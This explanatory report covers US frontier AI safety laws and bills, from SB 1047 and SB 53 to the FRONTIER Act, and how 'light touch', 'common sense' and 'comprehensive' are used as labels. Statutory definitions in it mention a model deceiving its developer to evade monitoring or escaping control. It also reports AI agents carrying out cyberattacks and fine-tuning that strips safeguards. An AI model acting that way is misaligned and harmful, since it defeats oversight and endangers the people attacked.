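# Light-touch and comprehensive AI regulation, and how frontier AI bills were framed

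## What frontier AI bills are

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that imposes duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It covers the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, but mostly not the banks, schools and hospitals that use them. California's legislature passed an early example, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Three states have since enacted such laws (California in September 2025, New York that December, and Illinois in July 2026), and a Republican and a Democrat in the US House have introduced a federal bill. Sponsors have tended to call these bills "light touch" or "common sense", and opponents have disputed that. Much of the argument is about details such as how large a model must be, and how much harm must be possible, before a law applies.

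### General-purpose models and training compute

Unlike a bank's fraud detector, which does one job, a general-purpose model can do thousands, such as drafting a contract, debugging software or explaining a chemical reaction, because its developer trained it on an enormous mix of text and other data and left the choice of task to the user. US statutes generally call this a "foundation model". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill of July 2026, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model above a certain size. Commentators use the terms more loosely. *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) treats foundation and frontier models as much the same thing, which is harmless in conversation but would cause problems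 in a statute, where duties apply only to the larger models.

The usual measure of size is training compute. A model is, underneath, a very long list of numbers called weights. During training a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far off the output is, and nudges the weights to shrink the error, again and again. Every nudge costs arithmetic, and training compute is the total count of those operations. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single sum or multiplication. It works like the distance on an odometer. (Hardware makers use the nearly identical FLOPS for speed, a steady source of confusion.)

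Most US bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations used in training. A data-centre chip of the kind AI companies were buying in 2023 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand of them would need about 116 days at constant full speed, which real clusters do not sustain. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

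The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the federal government on any model above it until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria. On outside estimates, no model then on the market had reached that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's lawmakers had already put the figure into SB 1047, and later bills kept it. SB 53 uses it. So did a failed Utah bill of 2026, HB 286, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of its California and New York counterparts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act keeps the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The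 EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

Copying explains much of the bills' reliance on compute thresholds, and convenience probably does too. A developer knows how much compute it is using before it releases a model, and nobody has to argue about what the model can do. The drawback is that compute doesn't directly measure a model's danger, which depends on what the model can do. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. Most of the bills also set a financial threshold. SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

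### What "catastrophic risk" means in a statute

These laws define "catastrophic risk" using figures. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act has one of the more careful definitions, and a risk must meet every part of it.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model must stand to contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

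SB 53 has the same two figures and a very similar list, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* sets out. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, required a tighter causal link. If another person used the model to cause harm, the harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, that person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Two bills with the same casualty figure can therefore cover rather different events.

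Under the FRONTIER Act, the definition excludes information that people could get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, as well as lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. A hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants is outside the definition. So is harm to fifty users in fifty separate conversations, because there is no single incident. Even an attack by an AI system acting on its own can fall outside it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks its agents had carried out. Unsupervised cyberattacks are on the list of conduct, but one that costs its victims $20 million and injures nobody is far below the threshold.

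Lawmakers have partly closed this gap by creating a second term, "critical safety incident", with a lower threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the term covers the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report these incidents, so a regulator can learn of a problem well before it reaches the fifty-person threshold.

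### The ladder of duties

A legislature that wants to reduce these risks can ask more or less of a developer. From lightest to heaviest, the usual options are these:

1. Publish: the developer writes down how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and posts the document for anyone to read.
2. Report incidents: the developer tells a public authority when something goes wrong, within a deadline, which is 15 days in SB 53.
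3. Test: the developer must check whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and act on the answer.
4. Mitigate to a legal standard: the law fixes how much risk is too much, as the 2025 version of the RAISE Act did when it barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".
5. Submit to audit: an outside body checks the developer's compliance or safety practice, every year in the Illinois law.
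6. Obtain a licence: the developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug.

A disclosure law makes developers publish and report without setting the standard they must reach, while a safety-testing law makes them test for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. The distinction is not sharp. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a frontier model, so the developer has to have done some assessment. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework, so a company that breaks its own published promises breaks the law, although it still chooses what to promise within some minimum requirements.

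The order of the ladder is rough, and audits are especially hard to place because an auditor can only be as strict as the rule it checks against. If the rule is "follow the framework you published", a yearly audit may burden a careful developer less than a legal standard with no audit at all. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier's judgment is much harder to make, and it could go against a company that had kept every promise it made.

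No US law or bill in the table below requires developers to hold a licence. The only licences are in the FRONTIER Act, and they go to outside verifiers. Emergency powers differ from licensing because they require nothing of the developer until an official uses them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days based on a preliminary finding or for a renewable 90 days based on a full one.

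### The laws and bills as of December 2026

Congress has passed no frontier AI law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left the states free to legislate first (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties cite federal inaction as their reason for acting, including the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia at a panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026) and the California Democrat Jerry McNerney (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

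The duties in a frontier AI law can begin months or years after the governor signs it. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's two audit laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, have the longest delay. They regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains, and the ban on unregistered auditors begins only in 2029.

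New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it be amended. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's approach. Descriptions of the act from 2025, including the $10 million and $30 million penalties they cite, are out of date.

Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill to leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. By the end of November she had released a summary of the new version but not the full text. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

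Newsom's proposals for California, published on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include mandatory outside testing, state safety standards and an emergency shutdown power. Together, these would make the state's rules much stricter than they are under SB 53. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office. None of it was law in early December, as Wiblin pointed out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature was due back on 7 December.

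| Law or bill | Place | Status, early December 2026 | Main kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024; duties begin in stages | Varies with risk: bans on some uses, safety requirements for high-risk systems, documentation for general-purpose models, testing and mitigation for the largest |
| SB 1047 | California | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Test and mitigate, with a yearly audit |
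| SB 53 | California | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and report incidents |
| RAISE Act | New York | Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and report incidents |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Publish, report incidents and submit to a yearly audit |
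| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026; pending in House committee while Trahan rewrites it | Publish, report incidents and submit to audit; for the largest developers, outside verification against a risk standard |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | California | Governor signed both on 9 September 2026; ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | None for developers; auditors must register, and may seek a state credential |

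## What "light touch", "common sense" and "comprehensive" mean

Calling a law "light touch" makes a claim about how much it demands, "common sense" about how many people agree with it, and "comprehensive" about how much it covers. These properties are independent, so a strict law can still be very popular. "Light touch" has the longest history of the three, mostly in disputes unrelated to AI.

### "Light touch" before AI

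Accounts of light-touch regulation in the United States usually start with the Clinton administration's 1997 policy on internet commerce, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The words "light touch" do not appear in its running text. Clinton and Gore called for a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" and, where government had to act, for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". The policy had conditions. On privacy, for example, the administration preferred industry self-regulation but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if that failed to protect people.

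Later officials applied the label "light touch" to earlier internet policy. In its fact sheet for *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, traced its own policy back to Clinton and a Republican Congress. In 2025, Judge Griffin wrote for a federal appeals court in *In re MCP No. 185* that the FCC had regulated the internet "with a light touch for nearly 15 years" after the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

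By then the FCC had used the phrase for two opposite policies. In its 2015 order, *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet*, it banned internet providers from blocking lawful content, slowing it down, or taking payment to speed some of it up, and added a catch-all rule against unreasonable interference with users. The FCC described the result as consistent with the "light-touch" framework that had helped the internet grow. It based its authority on Title II, the part of US communications law written for telephone companies, but declined to apply 27 of Title II's provisions and more than 700 FCC rules. In *Separating Fact from Fiction*, the FCC stressed that providers would not need approval for their prices or plans.

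When the commission reversed course in December 2017, the FCC (2017) described the 2015 rules in its press release as "heavy-handed utility-style regulation" and its own vote as restoring a "bipartisan light-touch regulatory framework". The final order, *Restoring Internet Freedom* (FCC, 2018), removed the bans and the catch-all rule but still required providers to disclose how they manage traffic, how their service performs and on what terms they sell it. The commission concluded that transparency was enough to protect an open internet and that rules on conduct did more harm than good. Supporters of disclosure laws for AI make a similar argument.

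Both commissions cited investment figures. In 2015 the FCC noted that after it adopted an earlier set of open internet rules, providers invested $212 billion from 2011 to 2013, more than in any three-year period since 2002. In 2017 it noted that investment had fallen two years in a row since the 2015 order. These totals are weak evidence of how regulation affects investment, because companies also change their network spending when technology or competition changes.

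The courts ruled on what the FCC was allowed to do, not on whether a light touch worked. A federal appeals court left most of the 2017 order in place, according to Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). The FCC adopted net neutrality rules again in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025 because the statute did not authorize them. The FCC now has little direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). The privacy group EPIC, which had backed the rules, called the ruling a "significant blow to consumer privacy" in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025).

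People often describe the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks before the 2008 crisis, as a light-touch regulator. Adair Turner, who became its chairman in 2008, objected to the phrase in *The Turner Review* (2009), his official report on the crisis, calling it "somewhat of a caricature" and "a term which the FSA never itself used". Three weeks earlier, though, he had told a parliamentary committee that the FSA's philosophy of regulation was "in retrospect" wrong and that politicians had pressed it to be "a bit more light touch", according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009). Journalists kept using the label. A trade report, *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation*, said he called the light touch a mistake, and Warner (2009) used the phrase in the headline of a column on the review, *Out goes light touch, in comes the iron fist*.

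Under the approach Turner described, the FSA checked that a bank had well-defined systems and processes but rarely challenged its business model. It trusted senior managers to judge risk, and it vetted people in key posts for honesty more than for skill. Such a regime can still cost companies a lot and miss the most important risk. The FSA and the banks devoted many skilled staff to Basel II, a new set of international capital rules, but paid too little attention to whether banks could run out of cash.

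Turner concluded that the FSA had not been "aggressive enough" in demanding changes to risky business models. But his evidence against light supervision has limits. He thought the failure to analyse risks across the whole financial system mattered far more than any failure in supervising individual firms. American banks also failed in the crisis, even though, he reported, a single US agency had more than 30 examiners on site at a bank of Citibank's size. The planned team for a major British bank was 10 to 20, none of them permanently on site.

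### Breadth and stringency

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written for committee members in September 2025, describes SB 53 in one sentence as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and as taking "a very light-touch approach". "Narrower" most naturally refers to breadth, meaning how many actors, AI systems and kinds of harm a law covers. "Light-touch" refers to stringency, meaning how much the law demands of those it covers and how harshly it punishes violations. Amendments had reduced the bill's breadth by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and its stringency by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

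A law can sit anywhere on either scale, so there are four combinations:

| Combination | Law | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and light | SB 53, California, as signed in September 2025 | It covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations, and it makes them publish and report without setting a safety standard they must reach. |
| Narrow and strict | SB 1047, California, as vetoed in September 2024 | It covered models above the same compute threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train, and it barred the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk. |
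| Broad and light | The FCC's broadband order of December 2017 | It covered every provider of mass-market broadband, on any technology, but required little beyond disclosure. |
| Broad and strict | EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | It covers AI across many sectors, bans some uses outright and sets safety requirements for high-risk systems. |

The broadband order regulates one industry and does not concern AI, but it is a clear example of wide reach with small demands. The EU AI Act's demands vary with risk, and it belongs in the strict group because of its heaviest duties.

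Penalties are one way to compare how strict the two California bills were. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused deaths, injuries or property damage would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

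People arguing about these bills often switch between breadth and stringency without noticing. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Extending the bill to smaller models would have met the first objection, but meeting the second would have required looser standards.

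The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar pair of requests about SB 53. They wanted a lighter bill, with at least 60 days to fix a violation. They also wanted it to cover more than large developers. They argued that small developers could build risky models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. An industry group can consistently ask for a law that is both broader and lighter.

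### Light compared with what

"Light" is a relative term, but people who use it rarely say what they are comparing the law with. Most uses in the AI debate compare a law with one of four baselines: no law, existing law, what companies have already promised, or stricter proposals. How light SB 53 looks, in its September 2025 text, depends on which baseline is used.

The law is a real burden compared with having none. Besides their publication and incident-reporting duties, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The trade groups made this comparison when they complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". But any law that imposes a duty is a burden by that standard, so the useful question is how much compliance costs.

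SB 53 changed existing law more in some areas than in others. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, and the trade groups argued that this made the bill's special whistleblower rules unnecessary. The expert group Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 noted that these protections may not cover an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, because doing so can be legal. The bill's publication requirements were a bigger change. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote that SB 53 would govern powerful AI systems "for the first time".

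The bill looks very light compared with what companies had already promised. Anthropic supported it partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. But a company can drop a voluntary promise, and Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. A bill can therefore constrain companies even if it adds almost no new work. It can also be heavier for some developers than for others, since a company with no published safety framework has to write one from scratch.

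SB 53 is lightest when compared with stricter proposals, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did. They described its enforcement as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. They also compared it with the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than SB 53's 15 days, and allowed fines ten times as high, or thirty times as high for repeat offences. Stricter proposals are the easiest baseline to abuse, because a sponsor can nearly always find a stricter bill.

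Different baselines also explain how the FCC could use "light touch" for two opposite policies. In 2015 it compared its rules with the whole of Title II, including price regulation, and they were light by that measure. In 2017 it judged the same rules against its treatment of the internet for most of the previous two decades, which made them heavy.

The existing-law baseline changes whenever a legislature passes a relevant law. In early 2025, a federal bill that only required developers to publish their safety frameworks would have been heavier than existing law in California. In December 2026, the same bill would add little there, because SB 53 already requires this. If the bill also overrode the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, it would be lighter than existing law.

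Calling a bill light touch therefore implies that it adds little to some baseline. If the baseline is what companies already promise, an opponent can refute the label by finding a duty that covered companies had not already taken on. If the baseline is existing law, the evidence against the label would be compliance costs or delayed releases caused by the new duties. Many sponsors also use the phrase as praise, which implies that a stricter law would not have made people much safer. A serious incident that the law's duties did nothing to prevent, and that a stricter rule probably would have prevented, would be evidence against that claim. Turner's account of the FSA is evidence of this kind about banking.

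### "Common sense"

Calling a bill "common sense" means claiming that reasonable people of any party would agree with it. The label doesn't indicate how strict the bill is. For example, laws against drunk driving are about as close to common sense as legislation gets, and people who break them can go to prison.

SB 53 shows that agreement on a bill has little to do with how light it is. The Assembly committee voted 10 to 0 for an earlier version that was much heavier than the one Newsom signed, with the audit requirement and a maximum penalty of $10 million still in it. The Senate had also passed an earlier text, by 37 votes to 0.

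Agreement on goals is easy to get, but it often disappears when someone writes down the duties. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 unless it was amended told its author that they shared his goal of safe and responsible AI development. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote "I agree with the author" that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The 1997 framework had the same weakness. The administration wanted regulation only for important goals with "broad consensus", which left open how to pursue them. Bradner (1997) reviewed a draft and found its principles "almost applehood and mother pie".

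Claims of consensus are easy to check. In its 2015 order, the FCC cited an "overwhelming consensus on the record" that carefully tailored rules would let investment and innovation flourish, and it noted that nearly 4 million people had commented. *FCC Votes to Approve New Net Neutrality Rules* (Savage, Frappier and colleagues, 2015) reported that the commissioners approved the order 3 to 2 along party lines. The commission reversed the order less than three years later.

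A sponsor who calls a bill "common sense" implies that people who usually disagree accept its duties as well as its purpose. Votes from both parties and backing from companies the bill would regulate support that claim. A party-line vote and opposition from well-informed groups that share the bill's goal but reject its means count against it. The record on SB 53 is mixed. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society and labour groups supported it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Low compliance costs are not evidence for or against the claim.

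### Two meanings of "comprehensive"

In debates about AI law, "comprehensive" usually describes a law that covers AI across many sectors, uses and harms. The EU AI Act is the standard example. But people also call a set of rules comprehensive when it covers every step of one activity, even if it applies to only a handful of companies.

SB 1047 is hard to classify because its author, Senator Scott Wiener, called it light touch, while a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as requiring a "comprehensive set of safety protocols". According to the analysis, before training a covered model, a developer needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, keep the results, and make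 reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. It also had to hire an outside auditor.

Those duties followed one activity from start to finish and fell only on developers of the largest models. The bill also covered operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. It did not regulate how employers, lenders or police forces use AI. SB 1047 was therefore comprehensive in the steps it covered but targeted in breadth. An opponent who quotes the phrase to suggest that California tried to regulate AI in general is misusing it.

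The phrase alone does not refute Wiener's label either, because a bill can cover many steps without demanding much at each one. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address ten matters, from capability thresholds to internal governance, but the same analysis describes the bill as very light touch because it lets developers choose their own approach to each matter. SB 1047's individual duties are better evidence against Wiener's label, especially the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff were also writing a year after the veto to explain a milder successor, so they had a reason to stress the contrast.

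What would disprove a claim that a law is comprehensive depends on which meaning the speaker intends. If "comprehensive" refers to breadth, a critic only has to name a major sector or kind of harm that the law leaves out. SB 1047 fails this test because it did not cover discrimination in hiring. If the word refers to steps, the critic has to find a missing step. For example, after legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53, the law no longer required anyone outside the company to check whether a developer was following its own framework.

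## SB 1047: was a safety-testing bill light touch?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and was calling it light touch by May. The legislature passed it at the end of August. The text changed so much before then that some fair objections from the summer no longer applied to the final bill, and some of Wiener's descriptions fit one version better than another.

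### From February to August

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. It had no cost threshold. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, the developer had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and refrain from training or releasing it while an unreasonable risk remained.

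A model's capabilities are hard to predict before it is trained. The California Chamber of Commerce called this part of the bill a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption. The Chamber went too far in concluding that this would stop developers from training frontier models altogether, since a developer without the exemption could still train one if it met the other duties. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made the assessment optional.

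In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption and made the bill stricter in two other ways. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), pointed out that telling a developer to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model arguably only asked it to try. The committee's amendments banned such releases instead. They also would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee also specified that only the legislature could change the bill's existing $100 million cost threshold.

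Wiener's amendments of 15 August mostly made the bill lighter. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill, though they also made the Assembly more likely to pass it. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The amendments removed the perjury penalty, scrapped a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, and limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also added some duties. Developers would now have to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, which they previously only had to send to the Frontier Model Division.

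| Provision | Introduced, 7 February 2024 | Assembly committee version, June 2024 | Passed, 28–29 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million; also large-scale fine-tuning of a covered model, at any cost | Same, but fine-tuning counts only if it also costs more than $10 million |
| Exemption for models the developer judges safe | Yes, by sworn certificate before training | None | None |
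| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026; no certificate needed |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Banned | Banned |
| Maximum fine on a developer | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | Same | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
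| Main overseer | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board |

Changes to the audit requirement would have made developers hire an auditor two years sooner but weakened the requirement, since a bad report would not by itself have stopped a release.

### What the final bill required

The California Legislature passed the final text on 28 and 29 August. Before training a model above both thresholds, a company needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut down every copy under its control, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for dangerous capabilities, how the tests allowed for changes others might later make to the model, and when the company would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company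 was following it. The company had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and show the state attorney general an unredacted copy of the protocol on request.

Before release, the company had to assess the model, take reasonable care over safeguards, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The same rules, including the ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk, applied before the company used the model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The company therefore could not avoid them by keeping a model in-house to write its software.

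Once the model was in use, the company had to review its protocol, hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes an AI system committed with limited human oversight. A final, open-ended category covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill put no number on "mass casualties", while the later laws set a threshold of fifty people.

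The bill also imposed duties on cloud companies, covering operators of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. When a customer bought enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and payment method, ask whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

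Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. The fines of 10% and 30% applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never wrote a protocol would have faced no fine until one of those things happened, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply. SB 53 is stricter about missing paperwork because it allows fines for such failures even when they harm nobody.

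Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, went further and wrote that the August changes let the attorney general sue only for a court order, and only after a disaster. But the bill as passed allowed fines for an imminent threat and did not require prior harm for a court order. Courts do generally require a threat of irreparable injury before they issue an injunction, as Calvin pointed out.

### Wiener's case, and the replies to it

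Wiener set out his argument in two letters. He addressed the first, *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), to developers and researchers on 20 May. He sent the second, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), on 1 July to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), both of which had campaigned against the bill. In it he called SB 1047 "a focused, narrow, and light touch approach to AI safety". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August, two weeks before the last big round of amendments.

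#### No licences, automatic liability or private lawsuits

Wiener's main evidence that the bill was light was what he had kept out of it. In May he wrote that he had personally rejected requiring a state licence to release a frontier model, imposing automatic liability for any damage a model caused, and letting any member of the public sue. The passed bill contained none of these. The only private lawsuits it allowed were by employees whose employer had punished or silenced them for reporting a problem.

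He overstated the point once, though, when he wrote that SB 1047 "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". The bill banned no model by size or type, but the introduced text required developers to refrain from training or releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk, and from June the committee's amendments made the rule on release an outright ban. In July he accurately made the narrower claim that the bill did not ban models above a certain size.

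The June version also came close to requiring a licence in practice. A developer would not have needed the government's permission to release a model, but from 2028 it would have needed a certificate from a private auditor accredited by the government. The version that passed did not include this requirement.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was heavy because company officers had to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm a model might cause and how likely their safety protocol was to fail. It did not claim that the bill required a licence. The officers' estimates are matters of judgment, and an officer who left out some unlikely disaster might fear prosecution. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative.

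Y Combinator put the worry much more crudely, warning in the passage Wiener quoted that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener was right that this was false, since perjury requires a deliberate lie, not just a wrong prediction. But even if no honest person went to prison, Andreessen Horowitz's version of the argument required only that lawyers be cautious, which is plausible. The August amendments removed the new criminal penalty by replacing the sworn certificates with ordinary statements of compliance, though companies would still have had some reason to pad their statements.

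#### Only the largest models

Wiener said that the bill would leave nearly all startups alone. When he first made this argument in May, he described the covered models as "today costing over $100 million", but cost was not yet part of the legal test. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities". As training methods improved, a small developer could have matched that performance for much less money and fallen under the bill. By July a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, which made his claim much stronger.

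Andreessen Horowitz replied that the $100 million threshold would do little to exempt AI startups, because even early-stage ones often spent more than that on training. Its main evidence was that many of them had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted only the compute cost of a single model, and a company that raises $150 million also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and running its product. Some startups would probably have crossed the threshold eventually, though only by spending more than $100 million on a single training run.

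The firm had a better argument about fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). A company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more took on a developer's duties, however little it spent. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and the price would fall as chips improved. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million and barred state agencies from changing that figure.

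Two of the firm's other claims about fine-tuning were wrong. It said at least three models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and these companies had trained their models from scratch, when no released model was large enough to be covered. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June text put the duties on "developers", and its definition did not include someone who made small changes to another company's model.

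The rules on modified models probably burdened the original developer more. In the June version, the developer had to provide reasonable assurance that copies fine-tuned by other people below the threshold would not pose an unreasonable risk. The committee's staff doubted this was possible. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. According to leaked figures, which the staff treated with caution, GPT-4 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. So a tiny amount of extra training might remove a model's safeguards, while the original developer remained responsible until someone had used nearly a third of the threshold compute to modify it.

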